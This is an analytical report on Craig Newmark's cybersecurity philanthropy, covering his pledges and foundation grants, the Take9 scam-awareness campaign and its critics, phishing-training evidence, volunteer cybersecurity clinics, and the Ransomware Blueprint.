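# Craig Newmark's Cyber Civil Defense Initiative and Cybersecurity Pledges

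## What Cyber Civil Defense is and how much has been pledged

Cyber Civil Defense is Craig Newmark's name for his cybersecurity grants and for the network of American nonprofits that receive them. Newmark founded craigslist, the online classified-advertising site, in the mid-1990s. He stepped down as chief executive in 2000 but kept answering customer-service messages for many years, mainly about spammers and scammers. He gives under the name Craig Newmark Philanthropies (CNP), which covers a private foundation and a separate 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may lobby and whose donors generally get no tax deduction. In April 2022, CNP announced more than $50 million for a coalition of groups that would teach Americans about cyberattacks and help protect them.

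The name refers to the home front of the Second World War and to the drills of the early Cold War, when American schoolchildren practised "duck and cover" against a nuclear blast. Newmark grew up with those drills. In his view, attacks on power grids and household devices have brought the fighting onto American soil, and ordinary people again have a part in the defence. *Cybersecurity*, Craig Newmark Philanthropies' web page on the programme, calls this "patriotism, for regular people". He also has a more personal reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC* (2022) reported that he told the security industry's yearly RSA Conference he had asked veterans' groups whether he should have served in the military, and they had replied that his fight should be for better cybersecurity.

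The analogy is loose in that governments organised wartime civil defence, whereas here a private donor pays private groups. Jen Easterly, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), praised the initiative in the April 2022 announcement. Her chief of staff, Kiersten Todt, told the RSA audience that private efforts like Newmark's were a critical element of the agency's own scheme for working with industry in real time.

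CNP set five aims in 2022. The first three were to educate both people with a home or business to protect and those who will protect the country, to open cybersecurity careers to people of any background, and to recommend and develop security tools. The fourth was to make tools easy to use, on the argument that a tool is only as good as people's ability to use it. Newmark planned to borrow from craigslist's approach to customer service for this. The fifth was to champion people in government and large technology companies who contribute to what CNP called equitable cybersecurity.

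Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, manages the initiative and now words the list differently. The new version keeps education, workforce and tools, adds headings for digital and civil infrastructure and for public awareness, and no longer has separate headings for usability and championing good practice. It fits the later grants better, since much of the recent effort goes to volunteers who protect small utilities and to Take9, a campaign to get people to pause for nine seconds before they click.

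### How the giving works

CNP has no employees. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Craigslist Founder Signs Giving Pledge and Narrows Focus* (2026), Newmark pays for outside accounting, legal and communications help and relies on established charities for much of the rest. Some of these charities pass his money on to smaller nonprofits, and others build networks that serve his goals. The Craig Newmark Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for 2022 lists two unpaid officers, Newmark at 40 hours a week and a chief financial officer at 30. Administrative costs that year were $186,266, compared with $41.6 million in grants.

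The clearest example of Newmark's regranting is outside cybersecurity. He sends applications from military charities to the Bob Woodruff Foundation, a veterans' organisation, which distributed $4.5 million of his money to 34 charities in 2024. In cybersecurity he works with a broader set of partners, including Aspen Digital and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. Ellen Pack, co-chief executive of the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the Chronicle that he encourages his grantees to hold calls with each other and find ways to collaborate.

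Grantees face few conditions. Shibu reported in *Craigslist's 71-Year-Old Founder Is Donating $100 Million to Cybersecurity. Here's Why* (September 2024) that Newmark does not require them to hit targets. The foundation's 2022 tax return describes every grant as "general purpose". Accounts differ on how charities are chosen. Shibu wrote that they could apply through the website and that Newmark vetted applications himself, while Granted AI, a service that extracts data from tax filings, describes the foundation as giving only to organisations it has already selected.

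According to the Chronicle, roughly half of the cybersecurity money goes to preventing scams and the rest to protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids. IT Brew's *Craigslist’s Craig Newmark pledges an additional $200 million in cybersecurity donations* reported a similar plan for the September 2024 pledge, with half for infrastructure and half for educating the public about data privacy and protection. Outsiders cannot check the split from the tax returns, because a general-purpose grant to a group that does both kinds of work could count toward either half.

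Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, likens this approach to MacKenzie Scott's because both donors let people closer to the work decide how to spend the money. The drawback is that results are hard to measure. Newmark told the Chronicle that for his cybersecurity and scam-prevention grants "there appear to be only indirect measures of effectiveness". This is partly because frauds that were prevented can't be counted, and partly because the grants have no targets or stated purposes, so no one has an agreed standard for judging grantees.

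For his giving to veterans' groups, CNP and the two lead charities at least promised to assess the work on an ongoing basis, according to the Bob Woodruff Foundation's announcement, *Craig Newmark Philanthropies Pledges $100 Million to Nonprofits that Support Veterans*. Newmark has also had a grant turn out disappointingly. In 2018 he gave $20 million to The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, which went through internal turmoil and was later taken over by another newsroom. He told the Chronicle that he "used to wing it".

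### The pledges

A pledge is a public promise of a total, a commitment is a sum promised to a named recipient, and a grant paid is money already transferred. Press coverage of Newmark often doesn't distinguish between them. Some of the figures also have more authoritative sources than others. CNP announced the 2022 and 2023 totals itself, but most readers got the two figures from late 2024 second-hand, from Shibu's summary of a Wall Street Journal article and IT Brew's summary of a Yahoo Finance podcast.

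| Date | Sum | Cause | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | More than $50 million | Cybersecurity | More than $30 million already awarded in earlier years; $20 million to follow within a year | Craig Newmark Philanthropies |
| 2023 | $100 million | Cybersecurity | A doubling of the 2022 total | CNP announcement |
| 2023 | $100 million | Veterans and military families | $42 million already awarded; $58 million over three years | Bob Woodruff Foundation |
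| September 2024 | $100 million | Cybersecurity | Reported as a new pledge | Shibu |
| November 2024 | $200 million more | Cybersecurity | Reported as an addition to September's pledge, for a total of $300 million | IT Brew |
| January 2026 | $100 million | Cybersecurity | CNP's own figure for the effort launched in 2022 | Craig Newmark Philanthropies |
| January 2026 | About $450 million given, $37 million more committed | All causes | Newmark's own count | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |

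Only about $20 million of the headline figure in the first row was new money. The $30 million already awarded included grants to some groups that mainly worked on other issues. The Stanford Internet Observatory and Harvard's Technology and Social Change Project were best known for studying disinformation and online manipulation, and CNP also counted its support for Wikipedia. CNP's $100 million veterans' pledge likewise included $42 million already given out. That programme includes some cybersecurity training and careers work, but it is a separate pledge and does not belong in a cybersecurity total.

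The September 2024 pledge appears to add to the $100 million of 2023 rather than restate it, because so little of the September pledge had been committed. The 2023 total grew out of the 2022 total, which included more than $30 million already spent, and the foundation then paid tens of millions more to cybersecurity groups in 2022 and 2023. By September 2024, more than half of the 2023 total should have been spent. But Shibu, citing the Journal, reported that just over 20 percent of the new pledge had been committed. Later in the same article, Shibu wrote that $88 million was still uncommitted, which would make the share 12 percent. These figures contradict each other, but both are far too low for a fund that had been paying out since before 2022.

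So the September pledge was probably new money, which would bring Newmark's public cybersecurity pledges at that point to about $200 million. This is an inference, and CNP's own page is evidence against it, since it still gave a single figure of $100 million in January 2026. But the page may be out of date, because it doesn't mention Take9.

The $300 million total has weaker support. Newmark's count of his giving to all causes offers a rough check:

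- In September 2024 his gifts and pledges since 2015 came to $400 million. A further $200 million would have made $600 million.
- In January 2026 he put the cheques he had written at about $450 million and his further commitments at $37 million, or $487 million together.

If the extra $200 million was real and Newmark counts his pledges the same way each time, at least $113 million of them still had no named recipient fourteen months after the podcast. The outstanding $37 million may also include very little for cybersecurity. In November 2024 he promised $25 million over five years to each of two military charities, the Bob Woodruff Foundation and Blue Star Families. Equal yearly instalments would leave $30 million to $40 million of that unpaid in January 2026, which is about as much as the entire $37 million.

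Newmark may still intend to give $300 million. He has the means: the Chronicle reported $154 million in the foundation as of 2023 and $392 million of craigslist equity in the 501(c)(4). He also told Yahoo Finance that he was working out how to handle his giving "over the next five to 20 years", so a slow start would not be surprising. A simpler explanation is that someone may have mistaken a running total for an additional pledge, since the $100 million of 2023 and the $100 million of September 2024 add up to exactly $200 million. This is a guess, but it would explain both the $300 million figure and why Newmark's own count shows no matching jump. CNP itself publishes a total of $100 million, and its separate pledges most likely add up to about $200 million. The $300 million figure comes from a single interview that has been retold twice.

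### Grants paid

A US private foundation must list its assets and grants each year on Form 990-PF, which the public can inspect. The foundation's own form is the best evidence for 2022. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are less certain because they come from extracts by Granted AI and by Grantable's *Craig Newmark Foundation*, and such summaries can differ from the form. The 2022 form has 80 entries totaling $41,599,500. GrantExec's *Craig Newmark Foundation* lists that total under 2023. Granted AI lists $83.2 million and 160 grants for 2022, double the form's figures, so it seems to have counted the form twice. Grantable lists 79 grants, perhaps because one of the 80 entries is a negative $209,000 for Harvard, which looks like a returned grant.

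The largest payments to groups with a part in cybersecurity were these:

| Recipient | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Cyber Alliance | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | none listed |
| Consumer Reports | $5 million | none listed | none listed |
| Aspen Institute | $4.25 million | $5 million | none listed |
| Common Sense Media | $2 million | $3 million | none listed |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $1 million | $2 million | $0.7 million |
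| Atlantic Council | $0.6 million | $3 million | none listed |
| Shadowserver Foundation | none listed | $1.1 million | none listed |
| All foundation grants, every cause | $41.6 million | $43.3 million | $12.6 million |

The seven groups received about $38 million over the three years, out of the $97.5 million that the foundation gave to all causes, including journalism and pigeon rescue. That total is slightly less than the $100 million pledged for cybersecurity alone. The $38 million is a rough figure. It overstates spending on cybersecurity because the Aspen Institute, the Atlantic Council and Common Sense Media also do a great deal of work unrelated to cyberattacks, but it also omits perhaps $4 million in smaller grants to training groups such as VetsInTech, Girls Who Code and Women in CyberSecurity.

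The table's cybersecurity grants for 2022 total about $20.4 million, close to the $20 million that CNP had promised to give within a year. CNP appears to have kept that promise, although the return does not date payments within the year and some may have gone out before April. There is less evidence of the 2023 doubling, which added $50 million to the pledge. The same groups received about $17 million across 2023 and 2024. The two largest recipients in 2023 were the military charities, which received $18.3 million between them.

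The foundation's giving then fell by 71 percent in 2024, to seven grants worth $12.6 million. Of this, $10 million went to a donor-advised fund at Fidelity, a charitable account where money counts as given once it goes in and the donor later recommends which charities should receive it. The sponsor's public filings do not link those later grants to particular donors. Only about $1.1 million went directly to groups with a cybersecurity role, the Institute for Security and Technology and Girls Who Code. The 2024 return covers only the first few months after the pledges reported that autumn, so it cannot show whether Newmark honoured them.

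The fall also does not mean that Newmark himself was giving less, because other money was clearly moving by other routes. He added $48.6 million to the foundation in 2022, but its revenue in 2023 and 2024 barely exceeded its investment income, so he seems to have stopped adding money to it. The Chronicle reported that the Bob Woodruff Foundation received $25 million from Newmark in late 2024, and Shibu reported $2 million for Common Sense Media under the September pledge. Neither group is among the seven recipients on the foundation's 2024 list. The most likely channel is the 501(c)(4), which files a separate return and does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. The amount given outside the foundation may be large. By one count, Newmark donated $81 million in 2022 through the foundation and the Craig Newmark Philanthropic Fund, and the foundation's grants make up only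 about half of that.

The foundation may also have spent money outside its grant list in 2024. It reported $15.9 million in qualifying distributions, the tax term for money spent on charitable purposes, which is about $3.3 million more than its grants. In 2022 the two figures were identical. Grantable's extract does not show what the extra money paid for. The returns list only the first recipient of each grant, so they don't show how much the Aspen Institute or any other intermediary kept for its own work and how much it passed on.

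## Teaching the public to avoid scams: Take9 and consumer tools

Take9, which Newmark founded in 2024 and runs with Aspen Digital, is the part of his scam-prevention work that the public is most likely to have seen. Its advice is to stop and count to nine before clicking, downloading or sharing anything online.

### How the pause should work

Many scams depend on people acting before they think. A text message reports a problem with a parcel or a bank account and demands an immediate answer, so the recipient taps the link. *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a national AP-NORC poll, lists parcels and bank accounts among the most common themes. Take9's theory is that nine seconds is long enough to interrupt the reflex to tap, so the person rereads the message and notices what is wrong with it, though this only works if they know what a fake looks like.

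The choice of nine seconds is partly marketing. Aspen Digital's launch statement, *Take 9 Seconds For a Safer World* (October 2024), credits "science" with the idea that a ten-second pause improves decisions in stressful moments, and marketing with the idea that people see nine seconds as just enough time to do something. Kiersten Todt, the former CISA chief of staff, was by 2025 president of Wondros, the agency behind the first campaign. In Wondros' *The Human Side of Cybersecurity*, she said the number came from talking to security chiefs and behavioural psychologists. She also said that eight to ten seconds of discomfort is often enough to turn a reaction into a considered response, but neither she nor the launch statement names a study.

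Wondros and CNP later entered the campaign for a social media award, and it became a finalist in the public safety category. Their entry, Shorty Awards' *Take9 Cybersecurity Campaign*, lists 44.3 million people reached, 28 million video views, more than 400,000 site visitors and a favourability score of 97 percent. It does not explain who was asked about favourability. The other figures measure exposure to the campaign, not whether it made people less likely to fall for scams. Site visitors amounted to less than 1 percent of the people reached, and Take9 keeps its fuller guidance on the site.

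Todt hoped to gather stories from people who had avoided a scam because of Take9. Such stories would show that the pause had helped someone, but people who forgot to pause, or who paused and were scammed anyway, have little reason to write in.

In June 2026 a new agency, Bully Pulpit International, relaunched the message as "Count Before You Click", with Count von Count, the number-loving vampire from *Sesame Street*. Ads of the World's *Count Before You Click* describes the first video, in which a fake bank alert interrupts a woman's exercise routine. The Count leads her through nine seconds of heel taps, and by the end she has spotted the red flags. The campaign's examples of red flags are misspelled web addresses, generic greetings and unrecognised numbers. According to MediaPost's *'Sesame Street''s The Count Takes On Online Fraud, Scams*, the campaign had seven videos and a 12-week run,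 with national television slots during the Stanley Cup Finals and the Tony Awards and streaming ads in Chicago, Miami and Atlanta.

### The objections of May 2025

The Count arrived a year after the trade publication Dark Reading ran a detailed attack on the whole idea, *Why Take9 Won't Improve Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Vishwanath, 2025). Bruce Schneier is a cryptographer and security writer, and Arun Vishwanath studies why people fall for phishing. They argued first that the pause is impractical. People click links hundreds of times a day, and pausing nine seconds before each of 200 clicks would take half an hour, which they said nobody would do. They also doubted that anyone had tested the idea on real users.

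They also thought that "Stop. Think. Connect.", an earlier campaign by the US Department of Homeland Security and the National Cybersecurity Alliance with much the same message, had not worked. They cited no evaluation of it, so this is expert opinion. They called the ten-second rule a folk belief and said that clicking a link is not normally stressful. The second point is only partly right, since a fake bank alert is written to cause stress. But they added that people who are alarmed may be too overwhelmed to reason well during a pause, and Take9's publicity contains no evidence against this.

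Schneier and Vishwanath's most important objection is that a pause adds no knowledge, whether it lasts nine seconds or longer. They say people get caught because they don't know what is risky, act out of habit, or rely on false rules of thumb, such as believing that a PDF is safer than a Word document. A pause addresses only habit. They would rather have a campaign first make people suspicious and then tell them what to look at and how to judge it. Some email programs already do this when they label a message as coming from outside the organisation or from a first-time sender.

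The last objection is that if a pause can stop an attack, whoever didn't pause seems to be at fault, when the real problem is that companies have built systems ordinary people can't use safely. Nobody asks diners to inspect a restaurant's kitchen before they sit down. Schneier and Vishwanath concede that the US government is unlikely to regulate the internet as it regulates restaurants, which leaves awareness campaigns as one of the few options, but they think Take9 has too little substance.

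They also argue that a company is only as safe as its most easily fooled employee, so raising employees' average ability to spot scams does little to protect it. This matters less for Take9 than for employers, because each scam that one person avoids at home is a gain whether or not the neighbours were fooled.

### How far the 2026 campaign meets them

In April 2026 Aspen Digital published survey results that bear on several of these points, though it did not present them as a reply to anyone. The survey was audience research, which Ads of the World credits to Bully Pulpit, the agency that then made the Count videos. MediaPost dates the research to the previous autumn.

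According to Aspen Digital's *Take9* (2026), 83 percent of respondents said it was generally up to them to keep people safe online, while 17 percent chose government or law enforcement. In a separate choice between themselves and technology companies, 76 percent chose themselves. Only 32 percent strongly agreed that they could spot a dangerous email or text, and only 22 percent that they knew which tools to use. A quarter took no action to stay safe. The campaign changed its language because 62 percent picked "online fraud and scams" as the most worrying of five terms, while 5 percent picked "cyberthreats". Aspen Digital concluded that Take9 should talk about personal losses rather than national security and start with the "sandwich generation", adults who look after both children and ageing parents.

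The 83 percent figure shows that people accept responsibility, not that they ought to carry it. It also depends heavily on how the question was asked, because respondents had to choose between themselves and one alternative. Consumer Reports got a very different order that same spring when it asked who was primarily responsible for stopping digital scams and offered several answers. Aspen Digital's *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), its summary of a joint publication, puts the owners of social media, messaging and sales platforms first at 29 percent, then the federal government at 18 percent, with individual consumers at 16 percent. Both results can be true, because looking after oneself and stopping scams are different jobs, but neither gives much support to a campaign that addresses only the individual.

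The survey supports the critics' point about knowledge. If only a third of people feel sure they can spot a dangerous message, telling them to stop and look isn't enough. The 2026 campaign partly fixes this because it now names signs to look for. But these are mostly the old signs, and Schneier and Vishwanath had already warned that phishing has moved on from obvious mistakes. In *Scams are part of everyday American life*, Higginbotham (2026) reported for Consumer Reports that one in five people said scammers had customised the most recent attempt with their personal details, and that about a third had encountered a scammer posing as someone they knew. People can't spot such messages by looking for a generic greeting. Scammers also take over real accounts and write to the owner's friends from them, so a message from a familiar sender may still be a scam. People might treat a message as safe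 because it has their name in it and no spelling mistakes.

The videos are more practical than the slogan. The woman in the exercise video pauses at an alarming message about money, which is a sensible time to pause, but the slogan still applies to "anything online". *Pause. Reflect. Protect*, from the older people's organisation AARP, avoids this problem by tying an "active pause" to particular triggers, in the way that schoolchildren learn to stop, drop and roll when their clothes catch fire. Take9 could adopt this approach without changing much else.

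The objection that the message is old is still unanswered, and there are signs that most people have already absorbed it. In Consumer Reports' *2025 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2025), 94 percent of Americans said they avoid clicking links in texts from people they don't know, the same as in 2024 and barely above the 92 percent of 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the quarter who told Aspen Digital's pollsters that they do nothing. Some people probably agree to a sensible habit when they see it on a list but don't otherwise think of it as a security measure. What people say about their own habits is also poor evidence. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) found that 86 percent of US adults were confident they could recognise a scam, yet 43 percent had interacted with a scammer. Even if Take9 made people feel more confident, they would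 not necessarily be safer.

### What trials of phishing training found

Take9's publicity cites no controlled test of the nine-second pause. The nearest good evidence comes from trials in which employers send fake phishing emails to their own staff and count the clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed one such trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, where 19,789 employees each received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023.

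The hospital system randomly assigned staff to five groups. Members of the control group who clicked the link saw only an error page. In the other four groups, a click brought up a lesson seconds after the mistake, which should be the best time for training. The lesson was either general or about that particular email, and it was either a page to read or an interactive exercise.

The training helped very little. With it, the odds of clicking were 9.5 percent lower and the average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password notice, while 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56 percent of all staff clicked at least once. The mandatory yearly security course made no detectable difference, since people who had just finished it did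 no better than people who had taken it long before.

One reason is that staff rarely finished the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of them. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than people who received one and left early, but they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier laboratory studies found larger benefits because their volunteers actually studied the material.

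The trial tested lessons, not pauses, on hospital staff reading work email, so it gives only a rough idea of what to expect from people at home with a phone. If a lesson straight after a mistake lowers clicking by less than two points, a television advert seen three weeks earlier will probably do less. Any effect may also wear off. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which the gains from training disappeared after one to five months, so a 12-week campaign would need repeating.

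One of the earlier trials that Ho and colleagues review is more favorable to Take9. Lain and colleagues had first found that among 14,000 corporate employees, trained staff clicked on phishing emails more often than untrained staff. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for failing the next test. Ho and colleagues infer that most of the benefit comes from reminding people that phishing exists. If so, a short reminder may help about as much as a lesson, and Schneier and Vishwanath may expect too much from telling people what to check. But those reminders had the advantages of coming from an employer and carrying a threat, which Take9 lacks.

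So a small benefit from Take9 is plausible but unproven. It would not be hard to test. An employer that already sends its staff fake phishing emails could show the Take9 videos to a random half of them and compare how often each half clicks.

### Consumer Reports and its tools

Newmark also funds work on the products themselves, which the critics of Take9 asked for. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests consumer goods, announced a $5 million grant from CNP to develop tools against cyberattacks, investigate AI systems and privacy problems, and expand its evaluations of online marketplaces and financial apps. Consumer Reports uses its findings to press companies for better products and governments for higher standards.

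The announcement is undated, but its claim that nearly half of Americans had experienced an attack or scam matches the organisation's 2024 survey, and it dates the first Newmark grant to just over five years earlier. The $5 million therefore seems to be separate from the $5 million on the foundation's 2022 tax return. The foundation's 2024 return lists no payment to Consumer Reports, so this is another commitment that Newmark may have paid some other way.

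Consumer Reports links three tools to his support:

- Permission Slip, launched in 2022, helps people use their legal rights over the personal data that companies hold. In May 2026 Consumer Reports announced a "next chapter" for it with DeleteMe, a data-removal company.
- Security Planner is a free online guide to protecting accounts and devices.
- AskCR is a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions.

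All three existed before the new grant, and Consumer Reports counts them among its work since Newmark's first gift. It also tested more than 1,500 models of connected products and digital services in that time. Of the three, only Security Planner is directly about avoiding attacks. Permission Slip could help indirectly, because scammers need personal data to personalise their messages, but nobody appears to have measured whether its users receive fewer scams.

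Product design matters after a scam victim has lost money. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), the latest joint survey report, found that 61 percent of victims who had paid by credit card got their money back, compared with 15 percent of those who had used payment apps such as Zelle or Venmo and 5 percent of those who had paid in cryptocurrency. Payment methods vary by scam, so the card does not explain the whole gap. But US law requires credit card issuers to protect customers against fraud in ways it doesn't require of payment apps, and that protection doesn't depend on whether customers paused before paying.

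### Are fewer people losing money?

Consumer Reports, Aspen Digital and the Global Cyber Alliance have published the Consumer Cyber Readiness Report every year since 2022. Newmark has funded all three, although an independent research organisation, NORC at the University of Chicago, carried out the surveys for the recent editions. The *2024 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* was the first to include survey questions about losses.

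| Share of US adults, except where noted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had ever encountered an attack or scam attempt | 46% | 46% | 91% |
| Had ever lost money to one | 9% | 9% | 17% |
| Attempt began by text or messaging app (of those who had encountered one) | 20% | 30% | 18% |
| Attempt began by email (same group) | 30% | 27% | 29% |

Scam losses did not change between 2024 and 2025, but more of the attempts came by text message. The shift was sharpest among people under 30, for whom the share of attempts that came by text rose from 13 to 40 percent. This makes it harder to teach people to spot scams by looking for clues, because a text contains less to inspect than an email.

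The 2026 column is not comparable with the other two. The new survey replaced one general question with a list of specific experiences, including spam from strangers, and counted anyone who had had at least one of them. Its count of people who lost money, 17 percent of respondents, includes the 7 percent who later got it back. It also asked where the most recent attempt had started, and 21 percent were unsure, up from 5 percent in 2025. The 17 percent figure is believable, since AP-NORC found the same share in June 2026, but the apparent doubling since 2025 is probably mostly due to the change in wording.

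Even with identical questions, these figures could not show whether Newmark's grants work. The loss question covers whether someone has *ever* lost money. A person who lost $200 in 2019 will always answer yes, so the total would hardly change even if all scams stopped tomorrow. A question about the past year would be more useful. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) found that 6 percent of Americans fell victim to a scam in 2025, compared with 24 percent at some point in their adult lives.

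Any real effect would also be too small to see in the yearly figure. Suppose that all 44.3 million people whom Take9 reached were adults with the average 6 percent risk, and that the campaign prevented one in a hundred scams among them. About 27,000 people a year would be spared, which might well justify the cost. But the national rate would fall by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, and the margin of error in the 2026 Consumer Reports survey is nearly two points.

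The surveys also have no comparison group, because they cover the whole country. Over the same years, phone companies improved their spam filters, and federal agencies went through layoffs and funding cuts, according to Consumer Reports. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* reported that AI also made scams cheaper to run. Any of these changes could hide a benefit of Take9 or create the appearance of one. Newmark accepts that he has only indirect measures.

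The Count campaign's streaming ads ran in only three cities, so comparing fraud reports there with those in similar cities, before and after June 2026, would provide at least a crude test of their effect. The national television ads would make any difference harder to detect, and many victims never report a scam. Choosing the cities at random before the next campaign starts would make the test better.

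## Protecting small organisations, utilities and shared internet services

An attack on a small hospital or water utility can endanger a whole town, whereas a scam usually costs one household money. In October 2026 a cyberattack hit Community Medical Center in Falls City, Nebraska. The hospital kept its emergency room open but sent critical patients elsewhere, and its staff worked on paper while it replaced its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). That July, hackers had attacked water systems in several states. Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation, according to Lyngaas's *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026).

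Small organisations often have no security staff, partly because large companies pay specialists more. The federal government concentrates on threats to national security, which don't include a single school hit by ransomware (software that locks or steals data so the attacker can demand payment). Free help is spread across states, universities and nonprofits that often don't know about one another. Stéphane Duguin heads the CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss nonprofit that finds security volunteers for other nonprofits. In CyberScoop's *Newmark initiative will bring online a network of civil defense hackers*, he complained that there was "no coordination mechanism".

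Some of Newmark's grants pay for people who help one organisation at a time. Others pay for guidance or services that thousands of organisations can use at once, which costs less per organisation but usually leaves each one with more of the work.

### How a clinic helps

A cybersecurity clinic is a university programme in which supervised students give free security help to local organisations, much as law students give legal help in a legal clinic. The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics, hosted by the University of California, Berkeley, has helped universities set up these clinics since 2021.

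Finding clients is the first job, and it is hard because an offer of free help from strangers looks like a scam. Adrien Ogée, the CyberPeace Institute's chief operations officer, said in CyberScoop's *Inside a new initiative to lend cybersecurity volunteers to organizations* that his volunteers' early pitch "sounded pretty shady". They now rely on endorsements from better-known names, including Newmark's. If a clinic can't take on a client, the consortium can refer the client to another clinic.

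Students then assess the client's risks, and some clinics run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. Next, the students help write security policies, plan for an attack and train staff. Much of this is advice, so the client still has to change settings and keep everything up to date after the students leave.

Volunteer programmes are weakest at making sure clients have support after the volunteers finish. Grace Menna and Sarah Powazek, who work on public interest cybersecurity at Berkeley, wrote in Aspen Digital's *States Are Leading on Cyber Volunteering* (2025) that programmes need better hand-off procedures and should help clients find permanent support, such as a paid security provider or a regional operations centre. They also conceded that the quality of help varies from place to place.

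CNP is also paying for a new clinic at New York University. NYU plans to pair engineering students with law students, since a shelter or health clinic that loses its clients' records has legal as well as technical problems. The NYU clinic will also serve schools and legal aid services.

The clinics' output has grown quickly. Claremont Graduate University's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics 2025 Highlights* (2026) counts 713 organisations helped in 2025, nearly half of them in critical infrastructure such as local government, healthcare and utilities. Dakota State University's *DSU celebrates five years of the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics* (2026) reports that by July 2026 there were 60 clinics, 44 of them in the United States, and that they had served more than 900 organisations since 2021. That leaves only about 200 organisations for all the other years, which seems low, so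 the 2025 figure may include some earlier clients. Neither source reports how many clients carried out the advice. Clinics could check by phoning each client six months later and asking which fixes were in place.

Newmark deserves only part of the credit for the cybersecurity clinics. Google's philanthropic arm put more than $25 million into American clinics, according to the Strauss Center's *Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics Welcomes 15 New Clinics*, and $1 million of it went to Dakota State's clinic. CBS News reported around 2023 that Newmark had given the Berkeley centre more than $2 million.

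Clinics may also be an expensive way to protect people. Help Net Security's *US states step up cyber defenses to protect local communities* reported that a Berkeley guide for state governments estimates that clinics generate between $12,000 and $150,000 of economic value a year. If that range is per clinic, a $1 million founding grant would take nearly seven years to pay for itself even at the top of the range. The guide estimates $1.4 million to $7.5 million for a state cyber corps, in which professionals volunteer under government oversight and also respond to attacks. The better case for clinics may be that they train students, more than 3,700 so far by the consortium's count.

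### The volunteer network and the Cyber Resilience Corps

In September 2024 CNP announced $1.2 million for a Volunteer Network for Civil Cyber Defense, with Berkeley, the CyberPeace Institute and CISA as partners. Part of the money was for existing projects such as the clinics' consortium. Later that year Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the CyberPeace Institute launched the Cyber Resilience Corps. CNP provided more than $2 million, and a CISA unit was among the partners.

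These are almost certainly the same project under two names, since they share leaders, a funder and a purpose. The $2 million probably includes the $1.2 million, so adding them would count some money twice. New Jersey's Civilian Cyber Resilience Corps has a similar name but is a separate, state-run body.

The Corps mainly connects programmes that already have their own volunteers. Its website, cybervolunteers.us, matches volunteers with programmes and lets organisations look for help. Ann Cleaveland, who directs the Berkeley centre, said in CyberScoop's *Cyber experts call for supercharging volunteer network to protect community organizations* that visibility was one of the first things volunteers had asked for.

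At the launch, Powazek said thousands of volunteers had been counted so far, and Ogée thought as many as 200,000 Americans might be willing to volunteer. But the volunteers already counted belong to the member programmes, several of which are older than the Corps. The Corps' leaders don't appear to have published the number of organisations that got help only because of it, which would measure its own contribution.

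### The ransomware Blueprint

Volunteers need to know what to fix first, as do organisations without a volunteer. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST)'s *IST Joins Cyber Civil Defense Initiative* (2022) announced a multi-year commitment of $2 million from CNP, mostly for work against ransomware. IST is a nonprofit think tank whose Ransomware Task Force brings together people from government, industry and civil society. In 2021 the task force made 48 recommendations, including one for a clear plan that organisations could follow. McIntosh and Stocchetti (2022) led the writing of that plan, *Blueprint for Ransomware Defense*, which IST updated in 2025.

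The Blueprint lists 40 safeguards, all from a longer set kept by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. Fourteen are foundational and come first. They start with an inventory of devices, software and accounts, because an organisation can't protect what it doesn't know it has. They also cover who gets access to what, how to deal with known software flaws, and staff training. The other 26 are more technical, such as automated backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The working group left out safeguards for detecting intruders because they were too complex for small teams, and advised hiring a provider to do this work.

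IST says the Blueprint protects against about 70 percent of common ransomware attack vectors. The figure began as an estimate based on work by the Center for Internet Security, which had matched its safeguards against a catalogue of known attack techniques. The Blueprint covered more than 70 percent of the techniques associated with ransomware. This does not mean it would stop 70 percent of attacks, because an attack usually combines several techniques and attackers can switch to ones that still work.

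IST then checked the estimate against real cases, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Putting the Blueprint for Ransomware Defense to the Test* (2023). The insurer Resilience shared information on about 100 ransomware claims from March 2021 to June 2023. It could identify the main security failure in 38 of them:

| Main failure | Cases | Does the Blueprint have a relevant safeguard? |
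|---|---|---|
| Attack on a vendor | 12 | Not counted |
| Unpatched software flaw | 8 | Yes |
| Phishing | 6 | Yes |
| Poor control of privileged accounts | 6 | Yes |
| Missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication | 3 | Yes |
| Badly configured system | 2 | Yes |
| Badly configured backups | 1 | Yes |

IST concluded that following the Blueprint could have prevented 26 of the 38 attacks, or 68 percent. But it counted every case with a matching safeguard as preventable, so the 68 percent is the share of attacks that did not come through a vendor. The main safeguard for the six phishing cases is staff training, which lowered clicking by less than two percentage points in the UC San Diego trial. If those six are not counted as preventable, the share falls to 53 percent. The share could also be higher, since some of the vendors might have been safe if they had followed the Blueprint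 themselves.

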